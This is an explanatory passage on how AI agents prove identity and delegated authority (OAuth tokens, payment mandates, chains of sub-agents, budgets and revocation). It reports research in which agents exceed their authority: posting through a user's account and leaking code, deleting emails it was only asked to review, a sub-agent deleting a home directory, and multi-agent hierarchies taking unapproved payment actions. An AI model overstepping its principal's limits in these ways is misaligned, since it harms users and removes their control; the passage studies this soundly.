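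### Four questions behind one login

When Ash's agent contacts the supplier, the supplier may want to know four things, each of which needs its own evidence: what software is running, which of the many agents using that software this is, who its principal is, and what the principal has allowed it to do.

A service that doesn't know what software it is dealing with may assume abilities that the agent lacks. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical doctor's AI agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials. The portal treats it as the doctor and gives it access to every patient record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can only read text, so it makes a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the portal's operators had known that the agent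 could only read text, they could have had a human review the video.

A supplier can't identify an agent by its software alone, because a hundred shops may run copies of the same product. If one copy starts sending absurd orders, the supplier will want to block that copy and keep serving the rest. Website operators often block bots by type instead, for example by blocking everything that uses the name GPTBot.

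The supplier also needs to know whose agent it is dealing with. South and colleagues describe a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent that process a patient's claim together. If neither can verify the other, an impostor could submit fraudulent claims in the hospital's name, or the insurer's agent could reject valid claims out of caution.

Proof of an agent's identity and ownership does not establish what its principal has agreed to. Birch's agent could prove which software it runs, which copy it is and that it belongs to Birch, and still have authority only to collect prices.

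### Acting for Alice or appearing as Alice

Suppose Alice wants an agent to book her a holiday through a travel site where she has an account. If she gave it her password, the site's records would show that she had logged in herself, and the agent could do anything she can do there, such as changing her address or cancelling a trip she has paid for. Engineers call this impersonation, even when the user has agreed to it.

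Under delegation, the agent uses its own name and shows that Alice has given it certain rights. The site can let it make bookings without letting it change her address. If Alice is unhappy with the agent, she can withdraw its access without changing her password. If there is a strange booking, the records show whether Alice or the agent made it.

Software usually handles this with tokens. A token, also called a credential, is a signed digital statement that a system can check before it allows an action. OAuth 2.0 is the main standard for letting one program use another on somebody's behalf. *Provable Authority* notes that an extension of OAuth 2.0 called Token Exchange can express both delegation and impersonation. The token names both Alice and the agent acting for her under delegation, but only Alice under impersonation.

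Impersonation leaves the other side badly informed, though it remains tempting because it works on websites that make no provision for agents. If Ash's agent logs in to the supplier's website as Ash's owner, the supplier may never learn that software is placing the order, or that the software has a $10,000 limit.

### Three tokens and what the service checks

South and colleagues propose a form of delegation that reuses systems many websites already have. With OAuth, a traveller can let a calendar service read her itinerary from an airline without giving the calendar service her airline password. OpenID Connect, which builds on OAuth, adds an identity provider, such as Google, that confirms to other websites who has logged in. The proposal extends this to agents in four steps:

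1. Alice logs in to her identity provider, which issues a user ID token. This is the same signed statement about her that websites receive in an everyday login.
2. She registers her agent with the provider, or the company that supplies the agent does so automatically. The agent has an ID token of its own, with a unique identifier and, if useful, a description of what the system can and can't do.
3. Alice signs a delegation token, which authorises the agent to act for her. It refers to the other two tokens, for example by their hashes, and contains any limits she has set. It should also have an expiry date or an address where others can check whether she has revoked it.
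4. The agent presents its credentials to the travel site, which checks them before giving it access.

The site has to confirm that both ID tokens are valid, that Alice's signature on the delegation token is genuine, and that the delegation token refers to this user and this agent. It also has to check that the delegation is still in force and covers what the agent is asking to do. If another agent presented Alice's delegation token with its own ID token, the agent reference in the delegation token wouldn't match that ID. If somebody changed the budget in the delegation token from $3,000 to $5,000, the signature check would fail.

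A thief who copied all three tokens might still get through, so a careful site would also require proof that the agent holds a secret key tied to them. *Provable Authority* warns that this proof doesn't help when malicious code is running inside the genuine agent, because the code can use the key too.

Writing down an agent's limits is harder than signing them. Ordinary software can easily enforce read-only access to one folder, but a permission to "draft a financial report" is much harder to enforce because the task could involve almost any file or tool. South and colleagues therefore recommend firm rules about which resources an agent may use, with instructions about tasks as additional guidance. An AI model can translate the user's plain language into such rules. In their example, a user gives an agent access to folders about "projectAlpha", except for financial ones. The model identifies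 the matching folders, and the user corrects and approves the result.

People can miss mistakes in a long list of permissions, and an attacker might trick the model into writing broader ones than the user wanted. South and colleagues leave testing the translation's reliability to future work. The agent could instead ask before each doubtful action, but users who receive too many requests tend to approve them without reading. Alice may also depend on the travel site to enforce her limits, since her own agent might ignore them.

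This approach has drawbacks even if everything works. Alice may have to authorise the agent separately at each service, and the identity provider could follow its activity from site to site. Verifiable credentials, a web standard for signed claims, would let Alice reveal only the facts each site needs. But OpenID Connect already has tested support for renewing and revoking tokens, which verifiable credentials would need extra work to match, so South and colleagues expect a mixture of the two to be most practical.

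They also expect these checks to reduce the need to rely on apparent authority. But the checks could hurt a supplier who ignores them, because it is hard to claim they reasonably believed Ash's agent could spend $24,000 when its token lists a $10,000 limit.

### When the principal is a company

A company needs a person to log in on its behalf, and that person's authority comes from a role, such as finance director. The role may pass to somebody else or lose some of its powers. A token that confirms Jane's identity doesn't show that she is still finance director, or that finance directors at her company may approve a $60,000 payment.

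In *Provable Authority*, from the vendor ChainIT, this information is kept in a versioned record separate from anyone's personal identity. The record states who may act, in which role, for what purpose, within what limits, during which period and with whose additional approval. In ChainIT's example, the governing body of Acme Corp allows Jane, the company's finance director, to approve vendor payments of up to $100,000, with a second approver above $25,000. It also allows her to authorize a purchasing agent to pay approved suppliers of cloud services up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 per month. The agent may not pass that authority on.

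Jane's grant to the agent goes into a log to which the system can only add. If she lowers a limit, the log gains a new entry, so an auditor can still work out what authority the agent had last March. ChainIT describes the grant as "necessary, not sufficient". It doesn't show that the software presenting it is the registered agent, or that a particular payment is within scope. The general test is roughly:

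may act = identity confirmed AND authority currently valid AND compliance decision favourable AND transaction within scope AND required approvals present AND budget and payment-system checks passed

Suppose two $4,000 invoices arrive together when the agent has only $5,000 left for the month. It could pay either one, but not both. The system reserves the money for one invoice before it considers the other, so only one payment goes through.

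If the agent proposes to pay a new supplier $50,000, Jane and a second approver must approve that exact payment. Their approval applies to a hash of the payment's details, including the amount and the recipient's account. If a fraudster changes the account afterwards, the hash changes and the approval no longer applies. The agent's own limit is still $5,000 for the next invoice.

Acme also has to decide how old the information about Jane's authority may be. A payment system that doesn't check her authority live relies on a signed snapshot of it. Under ChainIT's rule, the snapshot can't be older than the stricter of two limits, one for the payment's level of risk and one in the applicable policy. If the first limit is an hour and the second is ten minutes, a payment could still go through nine minutes after Acme removes Jane from her role.

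This is a vendor's account of its own architecture, and its claims are about what the design should achieve. Banks and card networks would also have to cooperate, because their systems don't generally accept ChainIT's credentials.

### Identifiers without a central provider

Some designs use decentralised identifiers (DIDs) instead of an identity provider such as Google. The holder of a DID creates it from a public key and proves control of it by signing with the matching private key. Anyone can check the signature. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that DIDs suit AI agents because operators can copy and retire agents very quickly, across platforms that don't share a registrar.

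If Ash's agent used a DID, the supplier could tell that the same key holder placed today's order and last month's. But anyone can create an identifier and call it Ash, so the supplier would need other evidence to link the key to the shop and to find out what the shop has authorised.

A valid decentralized identifier (DID) doesn't show which model is running. Ramil and colleagues describe an operator who registers a valid identifier, builds up a good reputation and then secretly swaps in a malicious model. Putting the model's hash in the identifier's public record doesn't reveal the swap, because the operator can leave the old hash there and run a different model.

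One proposal is to combine the agent's identifier with a fingerprint of the model, measurements of its behaviour over time and a signed, time-limited delegation from a responsible human. The behavioural measurements are meant to reveal whether the model has been swapped, but they can do so only if the new model behaves differently in a way that someone is measuring. The delegation addresses who is responsible for the agent, which a key alone cannot establish.

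### Mandates for purchases

A simpler record than Acme's is enough for a consumer, who can use the signed mandates of Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, describes a checkout mandate for the purchase and a linked payment mandate for the money, each with a receipt. The parties can use the mandates as evidence if they later disagree.

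Suppose Alice won't be available when her agent finds a suitable trip. She signs an open mandate with her constraints, such as a budget and a deadline. Once the agent and the travel site agree on an itinerary, a closed mandate authorises that specific checkout. According to the AP2 overview, the closed mandate can carry either the user's authorisation or the agent's. An agent acting alone uses a key that the user's open mandate has authorised, according to an explainer by Eco, a vendor.

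In that case, Alice's signature is evidence that she wanted a trip within her constraints, and the agent's signature is evidence that the agent chose this trip. The travel site would have stronger evidence if Alice had signed the closed mandate herself, because her signature would then cover the actual flight and hotel.

An open mandate can contain more than a budget. In an earlier version of AP2, the equivalent was an intent mandate, which PayPal explains let the user approve conditions "such as budget, product categories, or timing" in advance. A sample mandate in open-experiments' *AP2 Integration*, a third-party guide for developers, is for concert tickets under $500 near the stage. It names one permitted seller, requires refundable tickets, sets an expiry date and lets the agent buy without asking the user to confirm the cart.

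AP2 doesn't establish which agent is acting. For that, Eco points to Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which adds a signed agent identity to the agent's web requests.

Alice's mandate doesn't record the travel site's own terms, such as its cancellation fees. The Legal Context Protocol is meant to record them. The American Arbitration Association, which administers private dispute resolution, and the technology company Integra Ledger launched it in June 2026, with Google among the contributors. According to the association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, the agent retrieves the terms before it commits and checks them against a hash that the seller has quoted. The hash goes into the payment record, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. If the travel site later produces a version with a higher cancellation fee, that version's hash won't match the one in the payment record.

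A pre-launch draft of the Legal Context Protocol has four levels of evidence. At the lowest, the agent only finds the terms, and going ahead counts as implied consent. Higher levels add the hash, a signed acceptance, and links to services such as arbitration or escrow. In an example dispute in the protocol's documentation, the signature shows that the company MedTech committed to "Model 7500", a commitment it might otherwise have denied.

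The association says explicitly that the protocol doesn't make an agreement enforceable. An arbitrator could be certain which cancellation terms the agent accepted and still have to decide whether it had the authority to accept them for Alice.

Accounts differ on whether the protocol can stop a purchase. PYMNTS reports that it halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. The association describes it as an audit trail that doesn't sit in the payment path or block a deal. The accounts seem to differ because buyers can set their own rules. In an example from the protocol's documentation, the buyer's policy lets its agent sign for amounts below $10,000 and requires human approval above that. If a buyer had no such rule, the protocol would record the purchase without pausing it for approval.

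### A holiday for under $3,000

PYMNTS gives the example of a consumer who tells an AI agent to book a vacation for under $3,000. The agent could choose an airline, accept a nonrefundable fare, add insurance and split the trip into several charges without asking again. If Alice gives the same instruction, the budget settles very little:

| Choice | What "under $3,000" settles | What Alice could add |
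|---|---|---|
| Total cost | A $3,200 trip is too expensive | Whether the limit includes fees that she pays at the hotel |
| Airline and seller | Nothing, beyond the price | A list of acceptable companies |
| Refundable or nonrefundable fare | Nothing | A requirement that she can get her money back |
| Travel insurance | It has to fit within the total | Whether she wants it, and at what price |
| Several separate charges | The charges together must stay below $3,000 | A running total that the payment system enforces |
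| Dates and destination | Nothing | Acceptable dates and places, and a deadline for booking |

Even the budget can fail if the payment system compares each charge with $3,000 but never adds the charges up. Three charges of $1,400 would then pass, and Alice would pay $4,200. ChainIT's monthly limit for Acme's agent avoids this by reserving money from a shared total.

When Alice leaves a choice open, whether the agent may make it depends on a reasonable reading of her instructions. Picking an airline is surely part of booking a holiday. Buying a nonrefundable fare to save $40 is more doubtful if she has mentioned that her employer hasn't approved her leave yet. She could settle these points in advance, but then she would have done much of the planning herself. Many people will prefer to give a short instruction and hope that the agent understands it.

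### Do agents stay within a plain instruction?

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how agents behave when no technical controls keep them within their instructions. Their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, starts from 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond what its principal had asked for. For each case, they specified the instruction, what would count as completing the task, and which actions would exceed the agent's authority.

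In one task, a user asks an agent to find out why some code won't compile and lets it consult an online forum. The agent completes the task by reporting the correct fix, but it first posts a reply through the user's account, which it had no authority to do, and the reply reveals sensitive code.

The researchers varied the setting, the stakes and the pressures on the agent to expand the 44 cases into 286 tasks in ten areas, including travel, finance and healthcare. They ran each task in a simulated environment where the agent could take either the permitted or the forbidden route. A simulated user answered the agent's questions but didn't volunteer where the limits were.

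GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 each attempted all 286 tasks at both low and high reasoning effort in each of three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 6,864 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the results, and its verdicts on authority agreed with a human's in 97 of 100 sampled runs.

| Runs compared | Share in which the agent exceeded its authority |
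|---|---|
| All runs | 19.2% |
| Lowest and highest of the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness | 10.5% and 26.6% |
| Low and high reasoning effort | 19.3% and 19.1% |
| Forbidden action directly harmful, and not directly harmful (91 matched pairs of tasks) | 17.9% and 20.8% |
| Malicious instructions planted in the environment, and ordinary pressures (87 matched pairs of tasks) | 17.6% and 23.5% |
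| Agent consulted the user before finishing, and did not | 14.0% and 21.6% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them. But they built the tasks from situations in which agents had already gone wrong, so the figure is better evidence of how agents behave in situations known to cause trouble than in everyday use. The figure could also be too low for those situations, because the judge checked only for the forbidden actions on each task's list and could have missed others.

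Users would usually have had no obvious reason to suspect that an agent had exceeded its authority. Alice might be happy with her hotel and never notice that the agent had also emailed her employer about the dates. Agents completed 6,327 of the runs and exceeded their authority in 1,209 of those, or 19.1 percent. GLM 5.3 completed about 95 percent of its tasks, but it also had the highest rates of completing a task while exceeding its authority.

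Ordinary pressures caused more trouble than malicious instructions. That difference was statistically significant, but the one between harmful and harmless actions was not. Zhang and colleagues suggest that safety training may teach models to avoid harmful outcomes more than to respect the limits of a task. The experiment didn't test that explanation, but it could explain why an agent would refuse a hacker's instructions yet tidy an inbox it was only supposed to read.

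Agents that consulted the user exceeded their authority less often, even after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. Claude Sonnet 5 consulted the user in 45.6 percent of its runs, compared with 8.3 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Making an agent ask more questions might not keep it within its authority, however, since the runs in which agents chose to ask may have differed in other ways. The simulated user was also unusually consistent, whereas real people forget what they said, change their minds and are sometimes unavailable.

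The harness also affected the results. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in 13.5 percent of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9 percent in Anthropic's. A credential that names only the model therefore does not fully describe the software a supplier is dealing with. The tasks had a five-minute limit, so the results are weak evidence of how an agent would behave while managing Ash's stock for six months.

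### A valid grant and an unwanted purchase

Tighter credentials could prevent some of these failures. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, Emily asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete, and finds that it has already archived and deleted several. If she had given the agent read-only access to her inbox, it could have made suggestions but could not have archived or deleted anything.

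Read-only access doesn't work for an agent whose job is to buy things. Mondaq describes an office worker who tells an agent to reorder "the usual" printer toner. The usual toner is out of stock, so the agent buys a substitute from an unfamiliar merchant and pays extra for overnight delivery. The purchase is within the spending limit and the agent's substitution rule, and every credential is valid. The office can still reasonably object that nobody asked for a new supplier or overnight delivery.

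The credentials in that case prove that somebody gave the agent permission to spend money within certain limits, but not that the person intended this purchase. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an individual proposal submitted to the IETF, the internet standards body, makes a related point about OAuth. Even with an extension for more detailed permissions, OAuth authorises the range of actions a program has requested, but doesn't produce a named person's signature on the exact action taken.

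Alice could provide such a signature by approving the final itinerary, just as Jane approves the $50,000 payment. That would settle the choice of airline and the nonrefundable fare, but she would have to review every booking first. It also wouldn't protect her from a convincing fake because, as ChainIT acknowledges, a properly authorised person can still approve a payment after being deceived about who will receive it. If the hotel on Alice's screen doesn't exist, her signature will still be valid and match the payment exactly.

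## How authority passes down a chain of agents

When Alice asks an agent to book a holiday, it may hand the hotel search to one sub-agent and the payment to another. Her agent is then an orchestrator, which is the engineering term for an agent that assigns tasks to sub-agents and collects their results. The travel site receives a booking from software that Alice has never heard of. Even if the site has good evidence of what Alice allowed the orchestrator to do, it needs to know how much of that authority, if any, the orchestrator could pass on.

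### Leave to appoint a sub-agent

The starting point in law is the maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*, which means that someone who holds a delegated power may not delegate it again without permission. A principal usually picks a human agent for their judgment and honesty. If a shop owner hires an experienced buyer to choose her stock, she hasn't agreed to pay for stock chosen by someone else the buyer appoints.

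A principal's permission to delegate doesn't have to be explicit. Courts may infer it from the customs of a trade, from the nature of the job (a company that serves as an agent can only act through people), or from an emergency in which the agent can't reach the principal. A human agent may also give others work that takes no judgment, such as delivering a document. Under the Restatement, a human agent may appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority to do so, and is then responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. That responsibility gives the principal little protection when the appointing agent is software with no money.

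Collecting prices from 200 websites is fairly mechanical, so Birch's agent could probably use sub-agents for it, especially if the product's maker advertises that it works this way. Birch's owner is much less likely to have agreed that her agent could find another company's agent halfway through the task and let that agent choose the suppliers.

Several software designers have also chosen a default close to the legal rule. In *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, Haklidir (2026) proposes that robots keep a record of each person's consent, including a flag that allows the consent to be passed on only if the person turns it on. In *FactGate* (2026), a gateway that controls which data agents can see, a human has to approve every grant to a sub-agent. In *L3M* (2026), a system for agents that create other agents, permission to create sub-agents has three levels: none, only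 temporary sub-agents that the system retires when the call that started them returns, or lasting sub-agents.

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) borrows the term "delegation" from contract law, where it means passing a duty to another party, who performs it for the person entitled to it. The comparison is useful for attaching conditions to a handoff, such as "expires in 10 seconds". But passing on a duty is different from passing on a power. A builder can pay a subcontractor to lay tiles without letting the subcontractor order a new bathroom in the customer's name.

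### Who can speak for Cedar

Computer scientists worked out a formal version of these rules long before AI agents existed. In *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992) wanted to let a computer work out who is behind a request it receives over a network. They use "principal" more broadly than lawyers do, for anything that can be the source of a statement, including a machine or an encryption key. Principal A speaks for principal B, written A ⇒ B, if others can treat anything A says as if B had said it too. For example, an encryption key speaks for its owner.

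A party can create this relation for itself under what Lampson and colleagues call the handoff axiom:

if B says (A ⇒ B), then A ⇒ B.

The party on the right of the arrow has to be the one making the statement. A second rule follows from the axiom and covers longer chains:

if C ⇒ B, and C says (A ⇒ B), then A ⇒ B.

So B can appoint A, and so can anyone who already speaks for B. Suppose Ash's owner has appointed the shop's agent, so that agent ⇒ Ash. The agent now announces that it speaks for Cedar as well. There are three ways it might try to prove this:

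1. Under the axiom, Cedar would have to make the announcement, but the agent made it.
2. Under the rule for chains, the agent would already have to speak for Cedar, which is what it is trying to prove.
3. Because the agent speaks for Ash, Ash also counts as having said "agent ⇒ Cedar". This helps only if Ash ⇒ Cedar, and Cedar has never said so.

If Cedar had signed a buying-group agreement, it would have said "Ash ⇒ Cedar" and the third route would work. But the full relation would be far too broad, because it would let Ash say anything in Cedar's name. Lampson and colleagues allow a narrower version that covers only certain statements, such as requests to read one file. The shops would want one limited to joint orders of up to $8,000 each.

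The theory also covers the agent's original message, "all three shops agree". The part about Cedar is a quotation, so the supplier can conclude only that the agent said Cedar agrees, because a party that quotes another could be mistaken or lying.

A proof of this kind is reliable only if its premises are true. The shops' shared purchasing account paid out on any message marked as approved by all, so whoever programmed it had in effect assumed that all three shops had approved any message with that mark. The $24,000 payment follows logically from that assumption.

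The rule for chains is more permissive than the law, because it lets anyone who speaks for B appoint someone else without B's permission. The 1992 paper's justification is that banning handoffs would achieve little, since the would-be delegate could ask the delegator to repeat each statement. This assumes the delegator is competent and available. A shop owner might object that her agent isn't using the judgment she chose it for if it repeats whatever a sub-agent tells it. If she wants the stricter legal default, someone has to build it into the system.

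### Valid grants that add up to too much

Most designs for AI agents allow handoffs but require attenuation, so authority can shrink along the chain but never grow. If authority(0) is the principal's original grant and authority(n) is what the agent holds after n handoffs, then

authority(n) ⊆ authority(n − 1) ⊆ … ⊆ authority(0).

*Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) lists the checks that keep a sub-agent's authority within its parent's. Every action and target in the sub-agent's credential must fall within those in the parent's credential, no numerical limit can be higher, and the credential can't expire later. The check also fails if the sub-agent's credential omits a limit that the parent's has, because a missing limit would mean no limit.

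Designers disagree about what to do when a sub-agent requests too much authority. *Bounded Agents* (2026) grants only the authority that the parent holds and the sub-agent's role allows, so a sub-agent that asked for $12,000 from a parent with $10,000 could still get up to $10,000. *L3M* refuses such a request outright. Refusal seems safer for purchases, because the parent can go back to the owner when a request fails, but if the sub-agent quietly receives less, the parent may plan to spend money the sub-agent doesn't have.

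Attenuation can hold at every step and still fail to protect the principal. Suppose Birch's owner lets her agent spend $10,000, and the agent authorizes two sub-agents to spend up to $8,000 each. Both grants are valid, because $8,000 is less than $10,000, but together the sub-agents can spend $16,000. Asor points out that creating a credential for a sub-agent doesn't cancel the parent's. If nobody tracks the combined spending, Birch's agent could also spend its own $10,000, bringing the total to $26,000.

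Credential formats usually rely on other systems to count sub-agents and track spending. Asor's format limits the length of a chain but leaves it to the infrastructure that issues the credentials to limit how many sub-agents one agent can appoint. In *AIP* (2026), a protocol for identifying agents and passing on authority, the budgets in credentials are ceilings, "not running balances", and the check doesn't track what the holder has already spent. Even a single sub-agent with an $8,000 ceiling could therefore make two $6,000 purchases.

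Birch would probably owe the whole $16,000 if the two sub-agents ordered from different suppliers. Each supplier would have seen a valid $8,000 credential and could not have known about the other order. The combined $10,000 limit would be a private instruction, much like the limits that apparent authority can override.

The simplest remedy is to make the sub-agents' spending limits add up to no more than their parent's. But if two sub-agents each get a $5,000 limit, neither can buy an $8,000 lot.

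A shared limit avoids this. In a demonstration for *Token Budgets* (2026), four sub-agents ran at the same time and paid for their calls from one pool capped at $0.05, spending $0.04 in total. The pool served them in order of arrival, and they got 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls, so the others can use up the budget before a slow sub-agent makes its calls. The program also allowed code to move a sub-agent's share but not copy it, and a version that tried to copy one wouldn't compile. This was a single demonstration on one framework, and it involved only a few cents.

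Shared limits can cover more than money. All the sub-agents under one *FactGate* grant share one data allowance, and if a parent and its sub-agent ask for the same fact, it counts once. *Bounded Agents* also caps irreversible actions and the number of handoffs.

A shared limit works only if the system reserves the money before a sub-agent places its order, as ChainIT's design does with Acme's invoices. Otherwise both of Birch's sub-agents could check the balance at the same moment, see $10,000, and each spend $8,000.

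It's harder to decide when to release a reservation. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe how a system can overspend even when nobody breaks the rules for dividing the money. In Birch's case, suppose one sub-agent has $6,000 and the other has $4,000. The first sends a $6,000 payment, but the confirmation gets lost. After ten minutes, the orchestrator assumes the payment has failed and gives the $6,000 to the other sub-agent, which spends its full $10,000. Then the original payment goes through, and Birch has again spent $16,000, this time without overlapping grants.

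Zhu and Wang would keep the uncertain $6,000 out of use, however much time passes, until there is reliable evidence that the payment succeeded or failed. If no such evidence ever turns up, the system writes the $6,000 off and nobody can spend it. Their accounting rule gives every dollar a place:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued.

While the payment is in doubt, Birch has $4,000 available and $6,000 quarantined, which adds up to the $10,000 that the owner issued.

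This caution can leave usable money idle. Zhu and Wang also prove that if sub-agents sharing a limit can't reach one another or a common record, they can't all remain free to spend the same unallocated money without risking overspending. The system has to divide the money beforehand or make them wait. Their tests used small formal models and simulated crashes, not live purchases. The guarantee also requires every payment to pass through a trusted gateway, so it wouldn't cover a sub-agent that found the owner's card number saved in a browser and paid with it directly.

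### How a credential records the chain

A supplier that receives an order from a sub-agent may want to see how the sub-agent got its authority. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), the internet standard for OAuth Token Exchange, provides a field for this called the "act" (actor) claim. If Birch's agent hands a task to a negotiating sub-agent, which hands the payment to another, the final token can list Birch as the subject and the paying sub-agent as the current actor. The negotiating sub-agent and Birch's agent appear inside that actor entry as earlier actors.

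The supplier can read the whole list but may not act on most of it. Under the standard, earlier actors are "informational only", and a service that decides whether to allow a request must consider only the current actor and the token's main contents. If the supplier distrusts the negotiating sub-agent, it can't use the sub-agent's entry to refuse the order and still follow the standard.

The "act" claim also cannot record the limits set at each handoff. The supplier can see that the paying sub-agent may spend $8,000, but not whether the negotiating sub-agent could pass on authority to spend $10,000 or only $5,000. The authorization server, which issues the tokens, writes the whole list without proof from the agents that they agreed to the handoffs. A separate claim, "may_act", identifies a party allowed to become the actor for someone else, which is the closest the standard comes to permission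 to delegate.

*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record for each handoff, which would show who delegated to whom and when, and could include the limits on the delegation. The authorization server has to sign every record, and the delegating agent should too. With both signatures, the server can't invent a handoff and the agent can't later deny one. The proposal also lets the server pause a handoff until the user approves it, for example when an agent delegates to an unfamiliar sub-agent or to another organisation's systems.

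But the agent's signature and the written limits are both optional. A system that leaves them out has only a list of names and times signed by the server, which isn't much better than the "act" claim.

Asor's proposal lets a supplier check the chain without contacting the server. Each credential contains a hash of its parent, and the supplier receives every credential in the chain. The supplier checks the signatures and hashes, confirms that no step widens the authority, and then compares the order with the last credential. If a sub-agent's real parent credential allowed only $5,000, the sub-agent can't present somebody else's $10,000 credential as the parent, because the hash won't match. A supplier that doesn't recognise a type of limit must refuse the order.

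The IETF approved RFC 8693 as a proposed standard in 2020, but it has not approved the newer proposals. Liu and colleagues' individual draft dates from June 2026 and expires on 8 December, and Asor's dates from August and expires on 28 February 2027. The IETF asks people to cite such drafts only as work in progress. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), another draft, proposes six ways to record a chain, some of which disclose only part of it. A supplier that built its checks around one of these drafts today might not be able to read credentials based on another.

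### Taking authority back

Suppose Birch's owner withdraws her agent's authority. The sub-agents have their own credentials, which may keep working. Under RFC 8693, exchanging one token for another is a one-time event that doesn't tie the two together, so whether a withdrawal carries over to the later tokens depends on how the system is built.

Short lifetimes limit how long a credential can do damage. In the theory of Lampson and colleagues, a chain lasts only as long as its shortest-lived link. If an agent's grant expires at noon on Friday, a sub-agent's credential that depends on it is useless after that, even if it is marked "valid until Sunday". Asor recommends lifetimes of seconds to minutes for credentials at the end of a chain, along with a published list of those withdrawn early. But suppliers work from stored copies of that list, so a supplier whose copy dates from 11:55 could still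 accept an order at 12:03 under a credential withdrawn in between.

Checking a live record at every request would close most of this gap. Ibrahim and Li store grants as links in a graph and check each request against the current graph. Once Birch's owner removes the link to her agent, sub-agents that depend on that link fail their next check. Each check requires a connection to the record, which Asor's design is meant to avoid.

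None of these methods can recall an order already sent. If a sub-agent sent an $8,000 payment at 11:59, withdrawing its authority at noon can stop it from sending another, but the first payment may still arrive. Zhu and Wang's scheme numbers successive periods of authority so that the payment gateway can reject new requests from an old period, and it keeps the $8,000 set aside until the outcome is known. Legally, an order that the supplier accepted before noon remains a contract. Apparent authority can outlast the withdrawal, so the owner also has to tell her suppliers about the withdrawal.

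It can also be unclear whether an agent has one grant of authority or two. Suppose Birch's owner and her business partner each authorise the agent to spend $10,000 on stock. If these are separate grants, the agent can spend $20,000, and if the owner withdraws hers, it can still spend the partner's $10,000, though she may think she has stopped it. But if the partner was only confirming the owner's grant, the agent could never spend more than $10,000, and withdrawing that grant should stop it completely.

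When an agent holds two credentials to spend money, software can't determine whether both cover the same money unless they record where it came from. *FactGate* keeps a separate account for each original grant, even when the same person issued them, so the limits on one grant don't apply to another. Zhu and Wang track each unit of budget from its source, so an agent that receives the same $10,000 by two routes can't count it twice. Liu and colleagues cover only single-line chains and leave the case where two paths lead to one agent for future work.

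### Limits that get lost without an attacker

These mechanisms restrict what a sub-agent can do with its credentials, but they don't ensure that it receives every limit the principal set. In July 2026, a user asked a coding agent running GPT-5.6 Sol to clean up one project folder, and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the behaviour and traced it to an agent with full access to the file system, which the user's request had not authorised.

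Xu and colleagues measured how often something similar happens when every agent is trying to help and nobody is attacking the system. They wrote 600 office tasks in eight fields, including finance, law and healthcare. In each task, the user asks for some preparatory work and reserves certain actions for later approval. For example, one task is to check pending vendor payments and prepare a batch of them, but not to issue or post anything before the user approves. The agents have tools for issuing and posting payments as well as the tools they need.

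Some runs used a single agent. Others used a hierarchy, in which orchestrators divide up the work and only the agents at the bottom operate the tools, or a group of peers who hand work to one another with nobody in charge. Five models attempted every task in every arrangement, with these average results:

| Arrangement | Tasks with an unauthorised action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.4% | 85.1% |
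| Two, four or eight peers | 0.6% to 0.8% | 85.7% to 87.0% |
| Hierarchy with one level of orchestrators, two workers | 2.7% | 93.9% |
| Hierarchy with two levels, four workers | 11.7% | 98.1% |
| Hierarchy with three levels, eight workers | 19.8% | 98.6% |

Adding a third level of orchestrators raised the completion rate by half a percentage point and the rate of unauthorised actions by eight points. The number of agents alone can't explain the increase in unauthorised actions, since eight agents working as peers rarely overstepped their authority. Depth may not be the only cause, because the deeper hierarchies also had more handoffs and tool use, and the experiment didn't separate these factors from depth.

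A single agent did much better in MasDrift than in AuthorizationBench, where agents exceeded their authority in about a fifth of runs. AuthorizationBench took its tasks from known failures, and its users didn't volunteer the limits on the agent's authority, whereas users in MasDrift stated them.

The choice of model clearly affects how often a hierarchy of agents exceeds its authority. In the three-level hierarchy, GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions in 1.0 percent of tasks and Qwen3.7 Plus did so in 33.5 percent. Xu and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the failure lies in the system rather than the model. But testing each model separately can be misleading, because a mixed team can do worse than either model alone. Hierarchies with GPT-5.6 Sol as the lead and the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano as the workers overstepped in 24.9 percent of tasks on average, compared with 1.0 percent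 for hierarchies made up entirely of GPT-5.6 Sol and about 9 percent for those made up entirely of GPT-5.4 Nano.

The handoff messages suggest why. In teams made up entirely of GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent doing the work received a weakened version of the user's limit, or none, in 44.7 percent of runs, but it usually stayed within the limit anyway. GPT-5.4 Nano did so less often when its instructions were similarly incomplete. These figures come from an AI judge that read the transcripts and agreed with human raters on about 91 percent of a sample, so they are less certain than the counts of unauthorised actions, which came from fixed rules.

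The researchers also tried two defences. One has a separate AI model turn the user's original request into a policy, and then checks every tool call against it. This reduced unauthorised actions in every team they tested and lowered overall task completion by 1.6 percentage points. The other passes the policy down the chain, where each agent may keep or narrow it, as attenuation requires. This prevented every unauthorised action, but it also blocked up to 54.5 percent of the calls that the tasks required and lowered completion by as much as 36.3 percentage points, because agents couldn't foresee what the next agent would need and narrowed its authority too far.

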